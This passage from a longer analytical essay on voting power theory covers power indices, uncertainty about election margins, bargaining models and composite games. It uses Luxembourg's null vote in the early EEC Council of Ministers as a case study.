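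Lindner and Machover conjectured that the Banzhaf version would hold at other quotas. Lindner and Guillermo Owen disproved this in 2007, and de Raaij and colleagues have now calculated the true limit. If weights of 1, 2 and 1 repeat indefinitely and a decision needs four-fifths of the votes, a player with 2 votes ends up with only about 1.66 times the power of a player with 1.

*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) concludes that such paradoxes are unlikely outside very small voting systems. Its example is the US Electoral College, where states had between 3 and 54 of the 538 votes. If every state voted at random, each state's power would be within 10% of a figure proportional to its votes.

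The argument for gradual decline is probably right for bodies like the Electoral College, but it hardly applies to a small player between two very large ones. The theorem requires each player's share of the total to become negligible, and two rivals with 48% each violate that condition however many other players there are. Napel makes the same point with a member who holds 51%, which leaves every other player null whether the remaining 49% is split among ten players or ten million.

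### An uncertain margin

The other argument for a slope works even with three players. Suppose that A and B will oppose each other and that C has weight c. C is pivotal when the margin is smaller than c in either direction. Before an election, or any other contest that fixes the rivals' weights, nobody knows what the margin will be. If it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that C will be pivotal is

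$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-c-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The first term is the chance that A leads by less than c or trails, and the second removes the cases in which B leads by more than c.

If c = 4, σ = 5 and A's expected lead is also 5, the formula gives Φ(−0.2) − Φ(−1.8) = 0.421 − 0.036, or about 38%. The next table repeats the calculation for other leads and degrees of uncertainty.

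| Standard deviation σ | Expected lead 0 | Expected lead 3 | Expected lead 5 | Expected lead 10 | Expected lead 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 50% | 38% | 11% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 95% | 69% | 31% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the top row, C's chance of being pivotal falls gradually, with no sudden drop when A's expected lead passes 4. As σ shrinks, the drop becomes sudden again. In the bottom row, C is almost sure to be pivotal at an expected lead of 3 and almost sure not to be at 5.

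Uncertainty about the margin helps C when A is well ahead but hurts C when the rivals are close. If the rivals are expected to finish level, C would be certain to be pivotal if the margin were known exactly, but has only a 58% chance of being pivotal when σ = 5.

Uncertainty also makes C's own weight matter again. If the margin is known to be zero, C is as useful to the rivals with 1 vote as with 4. With σ = 5 and an expected lead of zero, C's chance of being pivotal is 16% with 1 vote, 31% with 2 and 58% with 4. The chance is nearly proportional to C's weight as long as that weight is small compared with σ. This is much closer to what most people expect of voting power.

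The contest itself still has a step, because after the count C either can decide who wins or cannot. The slope describes C's chances before the count, so it matters to a small party that negotiates a pact before an election, and much less to one that waits until the seats are known. A party that expects its ally to win by 10 points has an 11% chance of being needed if σ is 5. If better polling reduces σ to 2, the chance falls to about 0.1%, although the expected result has not changed.

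### How uncertain real elections are

The coin-flip model behind the Banzhaf index also treats the margin as uncertain, but in a large electorate that uncertainty is very small relative to the total vote. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx show that a player's Banzhaf power in a large body roughly follows the normal formula with μ = 0. The spread σ is the square root of the sum of the other players' squared weights. For a million voters with one vote each, σ is a thousand votes, or 0.1% of the total. If real electorates behaved like this, a bloc with 4% of the votes would lose its pivotal power almost as suddenly as in the three-player table.

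Real electorates do not behave as the coin-flipping model predicts. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the model in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* by checking whether larger elections are closer in percentage terms. The chance that one vote decides an election with n voters is roughly the probability density of the vote share at 50%, divided by n. Under coin-flipping, results cluster more tightly around 50% as n grows, so this density rises with √n and the chance of a decisive vote falls only as 1/√n. If the spread of results is the same in large and small electorates, the chance falls as 1/n.

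Gelman and colleagues used presidential votes in every US state from 1960 to 2000, elections to the US House, the US Senate and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. Outside the presidential data, they dropped contests in which the loser had less than 10% of the vote. For each set of elections, they fitted a curve of the form cn^α to the gap between the parties. Under the coin-flipping model α would be −0.5, and with a constant spread it would be 0. The best fit for the presidential votes was −0.16, and in every other set α was also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

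Across all the data, α was roughly −0.1, so the chance of a decisive vote fell approximately as 1/n^0.9. In an electorate 100 times as large, a single vote is about 63 times less likely to decide the result. The factor would be 10 if voters flipped coins and 100 if the spread were constant.

Gelman and colleagues attribute the failure to swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so the effect does not average out as the number of voters grows. They checked this by removing the swings from the presidential data. They shifted each year's results so that the national vote was even, then assigned the 435 congressional districts at random to imaginary states. In these artificial elections the best fit was −0.494, almost exactly what coin-flipping predicts.

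Gelman and colleagues were concerned with fairness between large and small constituencies. Penrose had used the coin-flip model to argue that a nation of 400 million people should have only ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. Gelman and colleagues replied that votes roughly in proportion to population are fair, and that Penrose's rule would be unfair to people in large countries.

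For a small player between two rivals, the finding supports a gradual decline in power. Percentage margins in electorates of millions vary almost as much as in small ones, so uncertainty about the result does not disappear with size. One forecasting model of presidential elections, which Gelman and colleagues describe as fairly accurate, had state-level errors of about 3.5%. A σ of several points therefore seems realistic for a general election a few months away. The finding also counts against the earlier, steeper drop that the Banzhaf index gives for a large group of small voters, because that drop requires them to decide independently. But the finding comes from mass elections, so it is weak evidence about a council of six members whose weights are already public.

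### Elections that one vote decided

Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, counted how often elections came down to a single vote. Of 16,577 contested elections to the US House between 1898 and 1992, one had an official margin of one vote, a 1910 race in New York that the Democrat won by 20,685 to 20,684. Of 40,036 elections to state legislatures between 1968 and 1989, seven had a margin of one vote and two were ties. The frequency of such results fell roughly in proportion to the number of voters, which agrees with Gelman and colleagues.

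Mulligan and Hunter then looked up all ten cases in newspapers and found that only five of the margins had survived later counts. In the New York race, a recount found an arithmetic error, and the winner claimed a lead of several votes. A 1978 race for the North Dakota senate had a margin of one vote after one recount, but a second recount put the other candidate ahead by six, and he took office. After a tie in Rhode Island the same year, the state held a new election, which one side won by 508 votes.

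Some researchers have concluded that nobody can be sure, even afterwards, whether a single vote settled a result. Officials count carefully only when the first count is close, so a vote can also matter by making a recount more or less likely. Very close official results are rarer than moderately close ones, perhaps for this reason. Of the state elections studied, 29 had margins of one to four votes, while 46 had margins of 21 to 24.

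The winning threshold in a real election is therefore slightly uncertain. Geruso and Spears (2020), in *How Likely Is It that Courts Will Select the US President?*, add that very narrow results tend to end in litigation, so courts or election officials may choose the winner. This gives some support to the gradual view, but the range of uncertainty is tiny. FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* found 36 recounts in 6,929 statewide elections. Only three reversed the result, and in all three the leading candidates were within 0.06% of each other in the first count. Uncertainty over such a narrow range hardly affects a bloc with 4% of the votes, though it matters to a single voter.

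Gelman and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a zone in which the leader's chance of winning rises gradually from 0 to 1. Each vote in the zone changes that chance slightly, whereas with a sharp threshold, one vote at exactly the right point changes it completely. Averaged over all possible results, a single voter's chance of deciding the election is the same in both cases.

### Judging rules and forecasting results

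Defenders of the indices can accept all this evidence because they offer a priori power as a tool for judging rules, not as a forecast. Leech says an index "cannot predict the result of any particular vote", and Napel agrees that it may be of little help in predicting one.

Gelman and colleagues accept a priori rules but object to one whose assumptions fail in every set of elections they examined. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah extra electoral votes to compensate for being too firmly Republican to decide a presidential election. They also argue that treating all voters equally is not the same as treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. This answers a possible defense of coin-flipping, that it is the only neutral assumption because it respects each voter's right to choose either way. A model in which everyone is subject to the same swings treats voters just as equally,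 and it fits the data better.

That answer is convincing for scores above zero. But a score of zero, like North Hempstead's, stays zero however the other members vote, as long as the weights are known. Uncertainty gives C a chance of being pivotal only while A's majority is still a forecast.

A small player deciding how hard to bargain before the result is known also has to forecast that result, so the defence of a priori indices is of little use to it. It needs estimates of μ and σ, and its position can weaken simply because its rivals become more certain of the result.

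## The case that a player without a pivotal vote keeps some influence

The third view, unlike the first two, is that a player certain never to be pivotal may still have influence, because a power index of zero shows only that its vote cannot change the outcome. The player may have the right to make proposals, belong to a bloc that votes as one, or be a link in coalition talks. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* uses all three points to argue that Luxembourg had influence even though its vote was never pivotal.

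### The right to make proposals

Power indices are calculated from the votes on a proposal, without regard to who made it. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) adds the proposer to the theory. In the basic version of the model, a member selected at random proposes how to divide a fixed prize, and everyone votes on the proposal immediately. If a winning coalition accepts, the game ends. If not, the prize is multiplied by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, and a new proposer is selected at random. When δ is 0.9, each failed round reduces the prize by a tenth.

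Bargaining games with more than two players usually have many equilibria. Britz and Gersbach (2026) explain in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that theorists therefore focus on stationary equilibria, in which players act the same way whenever they face the same situation. This makes the game easy to solve. A player who rejects an offer will have the same prospects one round later, so it accepts anything worth at least δ times its expected share. The proposer forms the winning coalition that requires the smallest total offer and keeps the rest.

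Suppose that A has 51 votes, B has 45 and C has 4, and that each is equally likely to propose. Let x be A's expected share. One time in three A proposes, and it takes the whole prize because its own votes are enough. Otherwise B or C proposes and has to offer A δx. So

$$x=\frac13+\frac23\,\delta x,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{1}{3-2\delta}.$$

At δ = 0.9, A expects 83% of the prize. If C proposes, it offers A 75% and keeps 25%. A accepts because refusing would leave it expecting 83% of a prize that had shrunk to 90%, which is also 75%. C has a one-in-three chance of getting 25%, worth about 8%, and B is in the same position. At 49–47, when any two players could win together, each expected a third.

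C's expected share depends heavily on δ, as the table shows for three stages of the contest.

| Votes of A, B, C | C's Shapley–Shubik index | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 47, 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50, 46, 4 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 13.3% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 51, 45, 4 | 0% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 0% |

The last row supports the third view only if delay causes large losses. If A loses very little by waiting, it rejects any proposal that gives it much less than everything, and C gets almost nothing.

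In the middle row, at 50–46, C does worse than either index suggests, because its share disappears as δ approaches 1 even though it is still pivotal. Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, shows the same for [3; 2, 1, 1], which has the same winning coalitions. When players lose nothing by waiting, the veto player takes the whole prize if it has any chance of proposing, however small. With patient players, the bargaining model therefore produces a steeper drop than the indices do, one vote earlier.

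C's 8% at 51–45 also comes entirely from the rounds in which C itself proposes, because neither rival would ever give C anything for its vote. That is hardly leverage in the sense of what a player can obtain by offering or withholding its support. A one-in-three chance of proposing is generous for a player with 4 votes in 100. If each player's chance of proposing were proportional to its votes, C's expected share at δ = 0.9 would be 19% at 49–47 and only 0.7% at 51–45.

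Delay can hurt parties in coalition talks. Britz and Gersbach give the example of Germany, where forming a government has taken between a month and half a year since reunification in 1990. Parties cannot act in the meantime, and they risk being left out of the government. But a party that can win alone has little reason to sit through a round in which another party proposes.

Other procedures give a null player more ways to influence the outcome. Under what Britz and Gersbach call an open rule, a second member, also chosen at random, either endorses the proposal, which sends it to a vote, or amends it. They find that the proposer then shares its advantage with those who endorse. Their players all have equal votes, but the result suggests that a null player could get something in return for its endorsement even though nobody would offer it anything for its vote.

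The European Commission is a clearer case of influence without a vote. It has no vote in the Council of Ministers, which represents the member states. Under the EU's consultation procedure, the Council needs only a qualified majority to pass the Commission's proposal but unanimity to amend it. Napel and Widgrén point out in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers* that this makes the Commission's version easier to pass than any alternative. The Commission's influence doesn't depend on delay being harmful. C has no such protection at 51–45, because A can vote down C's proposal and later pass its own.

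### Two ways of being null

At 51–45, C is null because A is a dictator. In [6; 3, 3, 3, 1], the small player is null only because the other players' votes never total 5. No player can win alone in this game, so a null player who gets to propose can assemble a majority and keep what is left, as any other proposer would.

Suppose that all four players are equally likely to propose and lose almost nothing by waiting. Each large player then expects 30% of the prize. When the null player proposes, it gives two of them 30% each and keeps 40%, and a one-in-four chance of 40% is worth 10%. At δ = 0.9 its expected share is slightly higher, at 11.8%. The null player keeps a share even when the players are patient because the proposer can replace a large player who holds out for more, whereas nobody can replace A at 51–45.

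*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* limits the claim to games without veto players, a slightly stricter condition than that no player can win alone. In [10; 5, 5, 1], for example, the two large players can win only together, so both have a veto and the third player is null. Each large player can hold out, and the null player's share again falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

So the bargaining model and the indices can rank two players in opposite orders. C at 50–46 has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6 but gets nothing from patient rivals, while the null player in [6; 3, 3, 3, 1] has an index of zero but gets 10%. Whether some rival has become indispensable seems to matter most in this kind of bargaining.

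The difference between the two kinds of null player also appears when there are more than two options. Mayer (2018), in *Essays on Voting Power*, shows that weights equivalent in yes-or-no votes may not be equivalent in a choice among three alternatives. If the three large players in [6; 3, 3, 3, 1] each back a different candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, the fourth player's single vote breaks the tie. Adding candidates would not help C at 51–45, because A's favourite always has at least 51 votes.

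Players may also fail to notice who is weak. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) argues that this is hard to work out even under simple rules. A weak player who overrates her prospects will refuse offers she ought to accept, so a proposer may offer a more equal split to guard against refusal. This could help C at 50–46, when A needs one other player to agree and cannot be sure how either will respond. It could even help the null player in [6; 3, 3, 3, 1], if a proposer hasn't worked out that this player's vote never matters. It would help C little at 51–45, where anyone can see that A can win without C.

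Under simple majority, a third player between two larger rivals becomes null only if one of them can win alone. This is the less favourable way to become null, and it also limits the other two sources of influence.

### Membership of a bloc

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, distinguish a bloc from a coalition. Members of a coalition agree to act together once. A bloc fuses several voters into a single one for as long as it lasts, and so creates a new game. Theorists model this as a composite game, which has two stages. The players belong to separate groups N₁, …, Nₖ, and each group first decides its position by an internal game vⱼ. Representatives of the groups then play an outer game v̄, and each must follow its group's decision. A coalition S wins the composite game u if the groups that it controls can win the outer game:

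$$u(S)=\bar v\big(\{\,j : v_j(S\cap N_j)=1\,\}\big).$$

In [6; 3, 3, 3, 1], the large players X, Y and Z have 3 votes each and the small player D has 1. If X, Y and D form a bloc and decide its position by majority, with one vote per member, any two of them control the result, because the bloc's 7 votes are enough to win. D's Banzhaf index rises from 0 to 1/2, Z's falls from 1/2 to 0, and X's and Y's stay at 1/2.

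This calculation is simple because a member's Banzhaf index in the composite game is its index inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's index in the outer game, here 1/2 × 1. The Shapley–Shubik index has no such rule. Multiplying the Banzhaf indices in the same way gives Luxembourg a positive score as a member of a Benelux bloc.

Null players gain nothing by forming a bloc with one another. Adding a null player to a group never changes the result, so adding several doesn't either. In Nassau County's 1964 game, a bloc of North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove would still have had no power. To gain power from a bloc, a null player needs a partner that has power and will accept being outvoted inside the bloc.

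At 51–45, A is the only partner with whom C could form a bloc that has voting power. B and C are both null players, so a bloc of the two is also null, and A has no obvious reason to let C bind its votes.

But A's party may be divided. Suppose it consists of two wings with 26 and 25 votes and decides its position by an internal majority. The larger wing then controls the party, and through it the whole assembly. If C joined the party, the internal total would be 55 and the majority 28, so any two of the three could win. C would be pivotal again, between the two wings. The smaller wing would gain as much as C, while the larger wing would lose its control and would presumably try to keep C out.

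### A place in the chain of talks

The remaining model, a game with communication structure, is based on the fact that coalitions form through conversations. Two players have a link if they can talk to each other, and a coalition can form only if links connect its members, directly or through other members. The position value measures a player's power by the importance of that player's links. It treats the links as players and adds them one at a time in random order. A link is pivotal if it completes a connected winning coalition, and the two players at its ends each receive half of its Shapley–Shubik index.

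In [6; 5, 3, 2], when all the players can talk to one another, the link between A and B wins by itself, as does the link between A and C. Each of these links is pivotal in half of the orders, and the link between B and C is never pivotal. The position value is therefore 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, compared with 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index.

A null player can score because it may be the go-between. In [6; 3, 3, 3, 1], if X has already talked to D and D then talks to Y, the second conversation connects X and Y, completing a majority. In a fifth of all orders, the pivotal link is one of D's three. D receives half the credit for those, or 10%.

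If A can win alone, it doesn't need to communicate with anyone, so no link is pivotal and C scores zero. The table compares the models for a null player in three games, assuming that all players are equally likely to propose and that every pair is linked.

| Game | Why the last player is null | Bargaining share, δ = 0.9 | Bargaining share, δ approaching 1 | Position value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [51; 51, 45, 4] | One rival can win alone | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
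| [10; 5, 5, 1] | Two rivals can win only together | 4.8% | 0% | 16.7% |
| [6; 3, 3, 3, 1] | The other votes never total 5 | 11.8% | 10% | 10% |

The positive figures in the last column are somewhat doubtful. If X and Y can talk directly, it is unclear why they should owe D anything for passing a message. The result depends on conversations happening in random order, but players who expected to share the gains would avoid the intermediary.

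The model is more convincing when some links are missing. Suppose that the two large players in [10; 5, 5, 1] can communicate only through the third player. They need each other to win, so both of the third player's links are essential. Its position value is then 1/2, twice that of either large player, although its vote still cannot change the outcome. It is plausible that a mediator between two parties that cannot meet has this kind of influence, but it loses that influence once one of them no longer needs the other.

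### Whether this is voting power

Many index theorists would say that these models measure something other than the voting rule. Felsenthal and Machover, who treat the rule as an "empty shell", have proposed tests for any measure of a priori power. These include what *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) calls the dummy postulates: a null player must score zero, no other player may score zero, and adding a null player must leave everyone else's score unchanged. The reason given is that a null player is "effectively a non-player", so its presence should matter no more than a bystander's.

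Montero (2014) acknowledges in *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting* that Baron–Ferejohn bargaining does not meet these requirements. Adding D to [6; 3, 3, 3] lowers each large player's share from 33.3% to 30%, because D sometimes proposes. C can also end up with nothing at 50–46, despite being pivotal.

An index theorist can add that D's share comes from the model's assumption about how often D proposes. Montero herself describes the chance of proposing as a measure of bargaining power that need not be related to the voting rule. Someone who assumes that D proposes a quarter of the time has therefore already assumed that D has some power.

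In reply, *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* argues that composite games and communication links fall between the voting rule alone and actual politics. These models use legal and structural facts, such as a union that a treaty recognises, but no information about particular issues, past preferences or personalities. Felsenthal and Machover partly agree, and recommend composite games for modelling how the EU's institutions interact.

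The reply works best where the extra structure is as fixed as the quota. A right to propose that is written into a treaty is as much part of the constitution as the voting weights, unlike an equal chance of proposing that is assumed to make the algebra easy. The postulates are reasonable for a measure of what a vote can do, but they don't determine what a null player will obtain in practice, and calling it a non-player assumes without argument that it will obtain nothing.

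To measure how much the dispute matters, Napel and Widgrén compared the usual indices with a strategic model of the EU's consultation procedure. When they drew the Commission's preferences from the same distribution as the Council members', the indices closely matched the members' relative strategic power. The differences became substantial when they aligned the Commission with the middle position in the Council, because the indices counted cases in which a member was pivotal but the Commission could pass its preferred policy anyway. Procedure can therefore also take influence away from a player whose vote is pivotal.

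## Was Luxembourg powerless in the EEC Council of 1958 to 1972?

Luxembourg, the textbook example of a null player, was one of the six founding members of the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union. In weighted votes in the EEC's Council of Ministers, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the game was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Everyone agrees that Luxembourg's vote could never change the result of this game, but there is dispute about how much of the Council's business followed this rule and whether Luxembourg had influence by other means.

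### Five even weights

Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other supporters of a proposal had exactly 11 votes between them. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their votes could never total 11. Any proposal that passed with Luxembourg's support therefore had at least 12 votes from the other members. The smallest groups that could win were the three large states together, or two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands.

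Felsenthal and Machover examine the 64 ways in which six governments can vote yes or no. France is on the successful side in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32, the half it would get by luck alone. Of the 32 ways the other five members can vote, France is pivotal in 10, Belgium in 6 and Luxembourg in none. The six states have 42 pivotal cases in total, so the normalised Banzhaf index is 10/42 (23.8%) for each large state, 6/42 (14.3%) for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

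The Shapley–Shubik index can be calculated without Luxembourg, because its place in the order never affects which state is pivotal. Belgium is pivotal when exactly two large states and the Netherlands have joined before it. There are three such groups, each with a weight of 3!·1!/5! = 1/20, so Belgium's index is 15%. The Netherlands has the same index, and the three large states share the remaining 70%.

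Luxembourg's power index is zero at the actual quota of 12, but it would be positive at 11 or 13. At a quota of 11, Luxembourg is pivotal whenever two large states and either Belgium or the Netherlands have already joined, with 10 votes between them. There are six such groups, each with a weight of 3!·2!/6! = 1/60. At a quota of 13, it is pivotal after the three large states (weight 1/60) and after any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands (three groups, each with a weight of 1/30).

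| Quota | Each large state | Belgium and the Netherlands, each | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 12 | 23.3% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 13 | 21.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

If the quota had been one vote higher or lower, Luxembourg would have had as much power as Belgium, which had twice its votes. Luxembourg's small size therefore does not explain why it had no power. No member could win or block a vote alone, so Luxembourg was in a better position than a powerless member of a council where one could.

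The rule may have been deliberate, although the literature often treats it as an oversight by the negotiators. The evidence is second-hand. Weiler (1999), in *Luxembourg in the European Union*, cites the historian Gilbert Trausch as saying that the negotiators attached a note stating that Luxembourg's vote should have no effect on decisions. If that is right, Luxembourg signed the treaty knowing what its vote was worth in this kind of decision, and presumably expected to protect its interests in some other way.

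### A smaller share of the votes and more power

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the Community in 1973. The four large states now had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5, Denmark and Ireland 3, and Luxembourg 2. A decision needed 41 of the 58 votes. Luxembourg's weight had doubled while the other founders' had grown by a factor of 2.5, so its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it was no longer a null player.

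With 2 votes and a quota of 41, Luxembourg is pivotal when the states voting with it have 39 or 40 votes. No group of the other states has 39. The four large states together have 40, as do any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands, which makes five groups. The first adds 1/630 to Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index and each of the other four adds 1/504, for a total of 1/105, or just under 1%. Luxembourg's second vote added nothing, because all five groups are only one vote short.

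Weiler reports that Affuso and Brams named this the paradox of new members. Adding members to a voting body dilutes the existing members' shares of the votes, so they ought to lose power. The other five founders did, with Germany's index falling from 23.3% to 17.9% and Belgium's from 15.0% to 8.1%.

The next table shows Luxembourg's voting power through later enlargements. The power figures come from *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014), and the Banzhaf figures are normalised.

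| Period | Members | Luxembourg's votes | Quota | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–72 | 6 | 1 of 17 | 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 1973–80 | 9 | 2 of 58 | 41 | 0.95% | 1.58% |
| 1981–85 | 10 | 2 of 63 | 45 | 3.02% | 4.10% |
| 1986–94 | 12 | 2 of 76 | 54 | 1.18% | 1.80% |
| 1995–2004 | 15 | 2 of 87 | 62 | 2.07% | 2.26% |

Weiler attributes the gains to the new members, which were mostly small or middle-sized and gave Luxembourg more partners with whom it could complete a majority. Felsenthal and Machover attribute them mostly to "blunders in allocating weights". The figures for 1981 support the second explanation. Greece was the only new member that year, yet Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index tripled, and with 2 votes it had the same power as Denmark and Ireland with 3. When Spain and Portugal joined five years later, Luxembourg's index fell by more than half while Denmark's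 rose. Luxembourg's actual standing in Europe is unlikely to have risen and fallen in this way.

Luxembourg also gained very little power from the 1973 enlargement. Changing the 1958 quota by a single vote would have given it ten times as much.

### The other rules in the treaty

Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in 1957, sets out two versions of the 12-vote rule. If the treaty required a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, 12 votes were enough. "In all other cases" the 12 votes had to come from at least four states.

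Under the second version, the three large states still had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth state to win, which could be any of the other three, including Luxembourg. Luxembourg was therefore pivotal for one of the 32 possible groups of other states, which gives it a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/60 and a normalised Banzhaf index of 1/42. Its position was weak because it could decide the matter only if Belgium and the Netherlands had both refused. The rule covered matters such as the salaries of commissioners and judges. In 1965 the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* applied the same weights and the four-state condition to certain votes of the older Coal and Steel Community.

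When the treaty set no special rule for a decision, each of the six states had one vote and four votes were enough to pass it. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* notes that most decisions fell under weighted voting, so this default helped Luxembourg less than it might appear to.

Article 149 probably mattered more, because it already required a unanimous Council to amend a Commission proposal. Luxembourg could therefore block any Council amendment to exactly those proposals on which its vote was useless. The three large states could adopt the Commission's text over Luxembourg's objections, but they could not amend it that way. They could avoid the veto by persuading the Commission to change its own proposal, which the treaty allowed. A calculation that starts with the final yes-or-no vote leaves out this veto.

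The treaty also contained a second rule under which Luxembourg was null, which textbook accounts do not usually mention. For the part of the budget that paid for the European Social Fund, Germany and France had 32 votes each, Italy 20, Belgium 8, the Netherlands 7 and Luxembourg 1, with 67 needed. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the others had exactly 66. Germany and France together had 64, and the next total that any group of the five could reach was 67, so Luxembourg would have needed 3 votes to be pivotal. This result does not depend on odd and even numbers, as the earlier one did.

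| Decision | Requirement | Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a Commission proposal by weighted vote | 12 of 17 votes | 0% |
| Social Fund section of the budget | 67 of 100 votes | 0% |
| Other weighted decisions | 12 of 17 votes, from at least four states | 1.7% |
| Decisions with no special rule | Four of six states | 16.7% |
| Amending a Commission proposal | All six states | 16.7% |

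### Vetoes before and after January 1966

The weighted rules were mostly unused for the first eight years. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, every state had a veto until 31 December 1965. Deschamps (2006), in *More than ‘honest brokers’*, describes the same arrangement as postponing majority voting until the third stage of the transition to a common market, which began on 1 January 1966.

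Both descriptions are a little too sweeping. Article 7 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* let the Council, acting by qualified majority on a Commission proposal, make rules against discrimination by nationality. Because the article set no waiting period, the textbook game applied to that subject from the start, with Luxembourg as a null player.

French president Charles de Gaulle did not accept that other governments should be able to outvote France. In the summer of 1965, after talks on farm spending broke down, France stopped attending the Council. The boycott, known as the empty chair crisis, ended with the Luxembourg Compromise on 29 January 1966.

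The compromise concerned decisions that the Council could take by majority on a Commission proposal, the same decisions in which Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. When a member's "very important interests" were at stake, France held that discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five held that the Council should vote after a reasonable time, as the treaty provided. The text recorded both positions without resolving the disagreement.

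Sources disagree about whether the compromise gave Luxembourg a veto. The British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament, in an answer printed in Hansard (1974), that it was a practical understanding and did not formally modify the treaties. Antonakakis and colleagues agree that most lawyers see it as a political declaration, and they leave it out of their calculations. But König and Bräuninger (1998), in *The Inclusiveness of European Decision Rules*, write that it gave every member a veto until the mid-1980s. Luxembourg's index for Commission proposals stayed at zero if the compromise gave it no veto, and was one in six if it did.

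The second reading seems closer to how the Council behaved. König and Bräuninger cite a 1986 Council statement that it had adopted 40 proposals by qualified majority, three times the total for 1985. A Council that took only about a dozen such decisions in 1985 was rarely outvoting anyone. But a veto that rests on custom works only if other governments are willing to respect it, and they would surely respect France's more readily than Luxembourg's. Antonakakis and colleagues say something similar about large states in general.

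The textbook case, in which the 12-vote rule applied generally and no government had a formal or informal veto, lasted only four weeks. Majority voting became the general rule on 1 January 1966, and the compromise followed late that month, at the end of a boycott that had nearly halted normal business. The 12-vote rule remained law after that, and governments could use it for matters that none of them thought vital.

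### If the Benelux states voted together

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* argues that Luxembourg had power even under the pure 12-vote rule. It first argues that the Benelux states (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) were not really separate players. Belgium and Luxembourg had formed an economic union in 1922, and in 1958 the three signed a treaty for a wider one.

Suppose Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg decided their position by majority and then cast their five votes together. The Council would become the four-player game [12; 5, 4, 4, 4], in which any three players win. Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index would rise from zero to 10.0%, and its unnormalised Banzhaf index from zero to 3/16.

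The first figure is the same as the one for a quota of 11 because in both cases the smallest winning groups are the three large states, or two of them with any two of the Benelux states. For the Benelux states, agreeing to vote as a bloc would have had the same effect as lowering the quota by one vote.

Whether Luxembourg's partners would have lost power by forming this bloc depends on the index. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Belgium and the Netherlands fall from 15% to 10% each, and Luxembourg's entire gain comes from them. On the unnormalised Banzhaf index, they stay at 3/16 each, while the large states rise from 5/16 to 6/16. Nobody loses on this index because proposals pass more easily, with 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes passing a proposal, compared with 14 without the bloc. Belgium and the Netherlands therefore had a reason to refuse the bloc if the Council was dividing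 money, but they could include Luxembourg without losing power if it was making common rules.

The calculation assumes that the outvoted member of the bloc always followed the other two. This assumption has little legal basis, since the EEC treaty allowed the Benelux unions to exist but did not commit their members to voting together. The crisis of 1965 also counts against it. Deschamps describes the Dutch as firmly opposed to France, while Belgium and Luxembourg tried to bring France back. The three could not agree on a position for the Council meeting of 26 July. A bloc that decided by majority would have bound the Netherlands to the Belgian and Luxembourg line, but the Dutch kept siding with Germany and Italy. In such a split, Luxembourg's vote inside the bloc would have been decisive.

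A narrower bloc of Belgium and Luxembourg fits the history better, but the two would have gained no power by voting together. Their 3 votes could have achieved only what Belgium's 2 already could. With two large states they would have had 11 votes, so they would still have needed the Netherlands.

### If every government talked to every other

The second argument uses the position value, which credits players for the conversations that connect a majority. Luxembourg scores 0.1003, compared with 0.1525 each for Belgium and the Netherlands and 0.1983 for each large state. Luxembourg's score is almost the same as the figure for the Benelux bloc, but this is a coincidence.

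Suppose that Germany, France and Belgium are already in contact, with 10 votes between them, and that Luxembourg has spoken to Belgium. If Luxembourg then speaks to the Netherlands, their conversation connects all five governments, which together have 13 votes. Luxembourg receives half the credit for that conversation, although the two Dutch votes produced the qualified majority.

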